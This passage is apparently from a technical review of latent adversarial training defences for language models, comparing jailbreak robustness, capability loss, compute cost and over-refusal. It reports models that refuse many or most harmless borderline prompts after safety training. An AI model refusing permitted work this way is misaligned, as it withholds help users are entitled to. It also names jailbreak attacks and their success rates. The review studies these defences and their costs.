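Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench and tested on different ones. They describe the training data for the experiment as a whole but don't explicitly say that every rival method trained on the borderline prompts.

If every method trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts, the comparison is fair, and LAT's refusal rate rose despite that training. If only target-free training used such prompts, its lower refusal rates on Llama and Qwen may come from the data and not from its adversary. Any such advantage was not consistent, because Mistral refused more after target-free training than after DAT, ReFAT or DeepRefusal.

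The same question applies to LATPC, because its adversarial training data includes 128 OR-Bench prompts and its calibration stage was fitted on additional ones. XSTest is a fairer test of these methods, provided that none of them used it in training.

### Capability

The table shows how targeted LAT changed Llama 3 8B's scores on tests that have little to do with safety. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA contains factual questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the original model's, so the original scores 50 by definition.

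| Test | Untrained | After targeted LAT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 61.3 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 61.9 | Hu and colleagues |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 62.2 | Yi and colleagues |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.0 | 48.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | 52.4 | 51.6 | Yi and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0 | 46.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 45.8 | *Latent Personality Alignment* |

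Most of the losses are below five points, but the score on GSM8K, where the model has to work through a problem instead of choosing an answer, fell by 29.6 points. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose average over ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and TruthfulQA fell by only two points. Such a large drop on GSM8K would by itself lower a three-test average by almost ten points, unless the other scores rose. The two groups probably trained rather different models under the same name.

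Reported results differ even more for Llama 2. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, LAT cut a score for harmless prompts from 78% to 13%, and the MT-Bench score from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri and colleagues had found 96.2% compliance for their own LAT-trained Llama 2. A poor configuration could explain these drops, and Dékány and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the published LAT model. Developers who train their own version can't assume that its scores will fall by only a few points.

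A model can also give worse answers while losing little on multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues found that CAT lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by 0.1 points, but in Fu and Wang's tests, CAT cut the win rate of Mistral's answers from 91.0% to 15.8%. The models and training settings differ, but a loss of that kind would probably not have been visible from MMLU alone.

On Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 on an easier set of ARC questions, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 for CAT. DAT's extra robustness on this model therefore came with a small additional loss of capability.

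### The divergence penalty

One remedy is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the trained model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original's. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04. If it reverses the two probabilities, the penalty is 1.76. The penalty therefore allows small changes but strongly discourages a switch from answering to refusing.

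Sheshadri and colleagues preferred the penalty over fine-tuning on harmless answers but published no figures that isolate its effect. The closest comparison comes from Dékány and colleagues, whose LAT-trained Zephyr fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU when trained without the penalty.

A heavier penalty preserves more of the original behaviour but makes refusals harder to learn. Hu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and the number of attack steps, and at one setting DAT answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as the original model. At that setting, however, it was only about as robust to inpainting as earlier methods, which suggests that it had lost much of its advantage over them.

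The penalty also protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of text the developer computes it on. The LAT version of Llama 3 was trained with a penalty on ordinary UltraChat conversations, but its XSTest compliance still fell by 21.6 points. Adding borderline prompts should help, but the penalty would then also preserve the original model's mistakes by discouraging the trained model from answering harmless prompts that the original refused.

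### Correcting activations during use

LATPC, the method of Yi and colleagues, tries to undo some of the over-refusal after training. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that an activation $h$ comes from a borderline harmless prompt and not an ordinary harmless one:

$$P(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}.$$

If this probability exceeds a threshold $P_0$ close to zero, the program makes the smallest change that brings it down to the threshold:

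$$\tilde h=h+\delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \delta=\frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-w^\top h-b}{\|w\|}.$$

If $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $h=(1,0.5)$, the classifier's score is 5, a probability of 99.3%. With $P_0=1\%$, the score has to fall to −4.6, so $\delta=-1.92$ and the activation becomes about $(-0.15,-1.04)$. The later layers then process the prompt as if it were more ordinary.

| Model | Refused before training | After training | After training, with calibration |
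|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Calibration reversed 38% to 63% of the increase in refusals, but all three models still refused at least twice as many prompts as before training. The paper's main comparison lists the calibrated Llama's refusal rate as 26.2% instead of 36.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This difference affects the ranking because ReFAT's rate, 29.2%, falls between the two figures.

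Calibration also carries a safety risk. The classifier learns to separate borderline harmless prompts from ordinary ones, but the formula does not exempt harmful prompts that look borderline, so the correction could make them seem ordinary too. On Mistral, calibration raised the success rate of a random-search attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. It lowered the rate on Llama, as the earlier results for LATPC showed, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

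### What the adversary costs to run

Sheshadri and colleagues compare training compute by counting forward passes, which compute a model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Training against an adversary that takes eight gradient steps before each update takes nine pairs of passes per update, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. By their count, the full LAT method used 9 times as many passes as refusal training. Perturbing only the embeddings used just as many as the full method, because the full method's adversary can adjust all its perturbations in the same passes.

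R2D2, which optimises text suffixes during training, used 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training and 729 times as many as LAT. It used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. The pass count ignores that a suffix search can test many candidates in parallel, so GPU hours are the better guide to what a developer would pay, though suffix training is still very expensive by that measure.

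Counting passes can also make a method look more efficient than it is. Chen and colleagues give a figure of 0.31 passes per adversary for target-free training, because one batch of passes optimises 64 directions together. That batch still has to process all 64 directions, and it needs roughly 64 times the activation memory. By their timings, one direction takes 0.012 seconds, so a set of 64 takes about 0.77 seconds. LAT's single adversary takes 0.85 seconds and ReFAT's takes 0.24. If the memory is available, a developer can therefore get 64 adversaries from target-free training in about the time LAT takes to produce one.

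### Training small edits to the activations

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step adversary accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. Its methods reduce the computation needed for both the defence and the attack.

For the defence, they freeze the model and train a small edit to its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT):

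$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ selects a few directions in activation space. The edit replaces the activation's components along those directions with learned values, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. If $R$ selects only the first number in $(5,2)$ and the learned value is 1, the result is $(1,2)$.

He et al. prove that correcting only the last token is generally not enough, because attention can carry the effects of an attack from earlier tokens. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

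For the attack, they remove a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward networks, search for a perturbation on this smaller model, and then apply it to the full model. They choose which neurons to keep by estimating how much each one affects the loss, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Pruning this way raised GCG's success rate on Pythia only from 26% to 33%. Removing the same number of neurons at random raised it to 95%, presumably because the perturbations no longer worked well on the full model.

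Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average. The reduction was 16% on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, and 41% on Qwen 2.5 3B. Peak memory fell by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to a developer with a single processor. The edits contain at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

The method that used less compute was also less robust. On Llama, GCG succeeded against it 15% of the time, compared with 2% for standard LAT and 97% with no defence. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded against it 38% of the time, compared with 6% for LAT. The experiments by He and colleagues covered only classifiers for film reviews, spam and password matching, so an attack succeeded when it changed a label. Their results don't show whether such small edits could keep a chatbot from writing harmful answers.

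### Training on personality traits

*Latent Personality Alignment* presents LPA, a method meant to need less training data. LPA trains a model to agree with 45 statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with 21 that describe undesirable traits. During training, an adversary perturbs the model's activations to reverse these answers. Training takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT.

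According to the paper, LPA uses more than 1,000 times fewer examples than LAT. Most of the difference is harmless conversations, which are easy to obtain and make up 150,000 of LAT's 154,500 examples. It is more useful that LPA doesn't need the other 4,500 examples, which are harmful.

LPA protected Llama 3 8B about as well as LAT did, cutting GCG's success rate from 27% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. The model's GSM8K score fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%. Training on the opposite answers raised TAP's success rate from 26% on the original model to 38%, so the content of the statements evidently matters.

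The method lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 2 only slightly, from 40% to 34%. A version tuned for robustness lowered it to 16% but also cut the score for harmless prompts from 78% to 60%. The developers chose among many training settings by attack success rate, so the results are somewhat optimistic if the final tests used the same attacks.

LPA doesn't solve over-refusal either. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, it refused 97.3% of harmless prompts and LAT refused 99.6%, a difference the paper describes as better calibration. In the paper's own table, Llama 3's MT-Bench score falls from 0.794 to 0.734 with LPA and to 0.763 with LAT, although the paper claims that LPA reduces performance by at most 0.9%.

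### The size of the tested models

All the models in the 2024 experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest model Hu and colleagues used had 14 billion, and they trained it with CAT, MixAT and DAT, but not LAT. Dékány and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with LAT, and used CAT and MixAT on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These tests give little reason to expect that larger models will avoid the increase in refusals of harmless requests. CAT lowered XSTest compliance by 19.6 points on Llama 3 8B and by 20.4 points on Qwen 2.5 14B, though the two models differ in more than size.

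These results also give little information about use in products. Sheshadri and colleagues put their LAT-trained Llama 3 online as a research demo and said that it was not a product. A company serving the public would need to know how often its own users' harmless requests resemble XSTest prompts, because a model that refuses more than half of those prompts may still answer nearly all other harmless requests.
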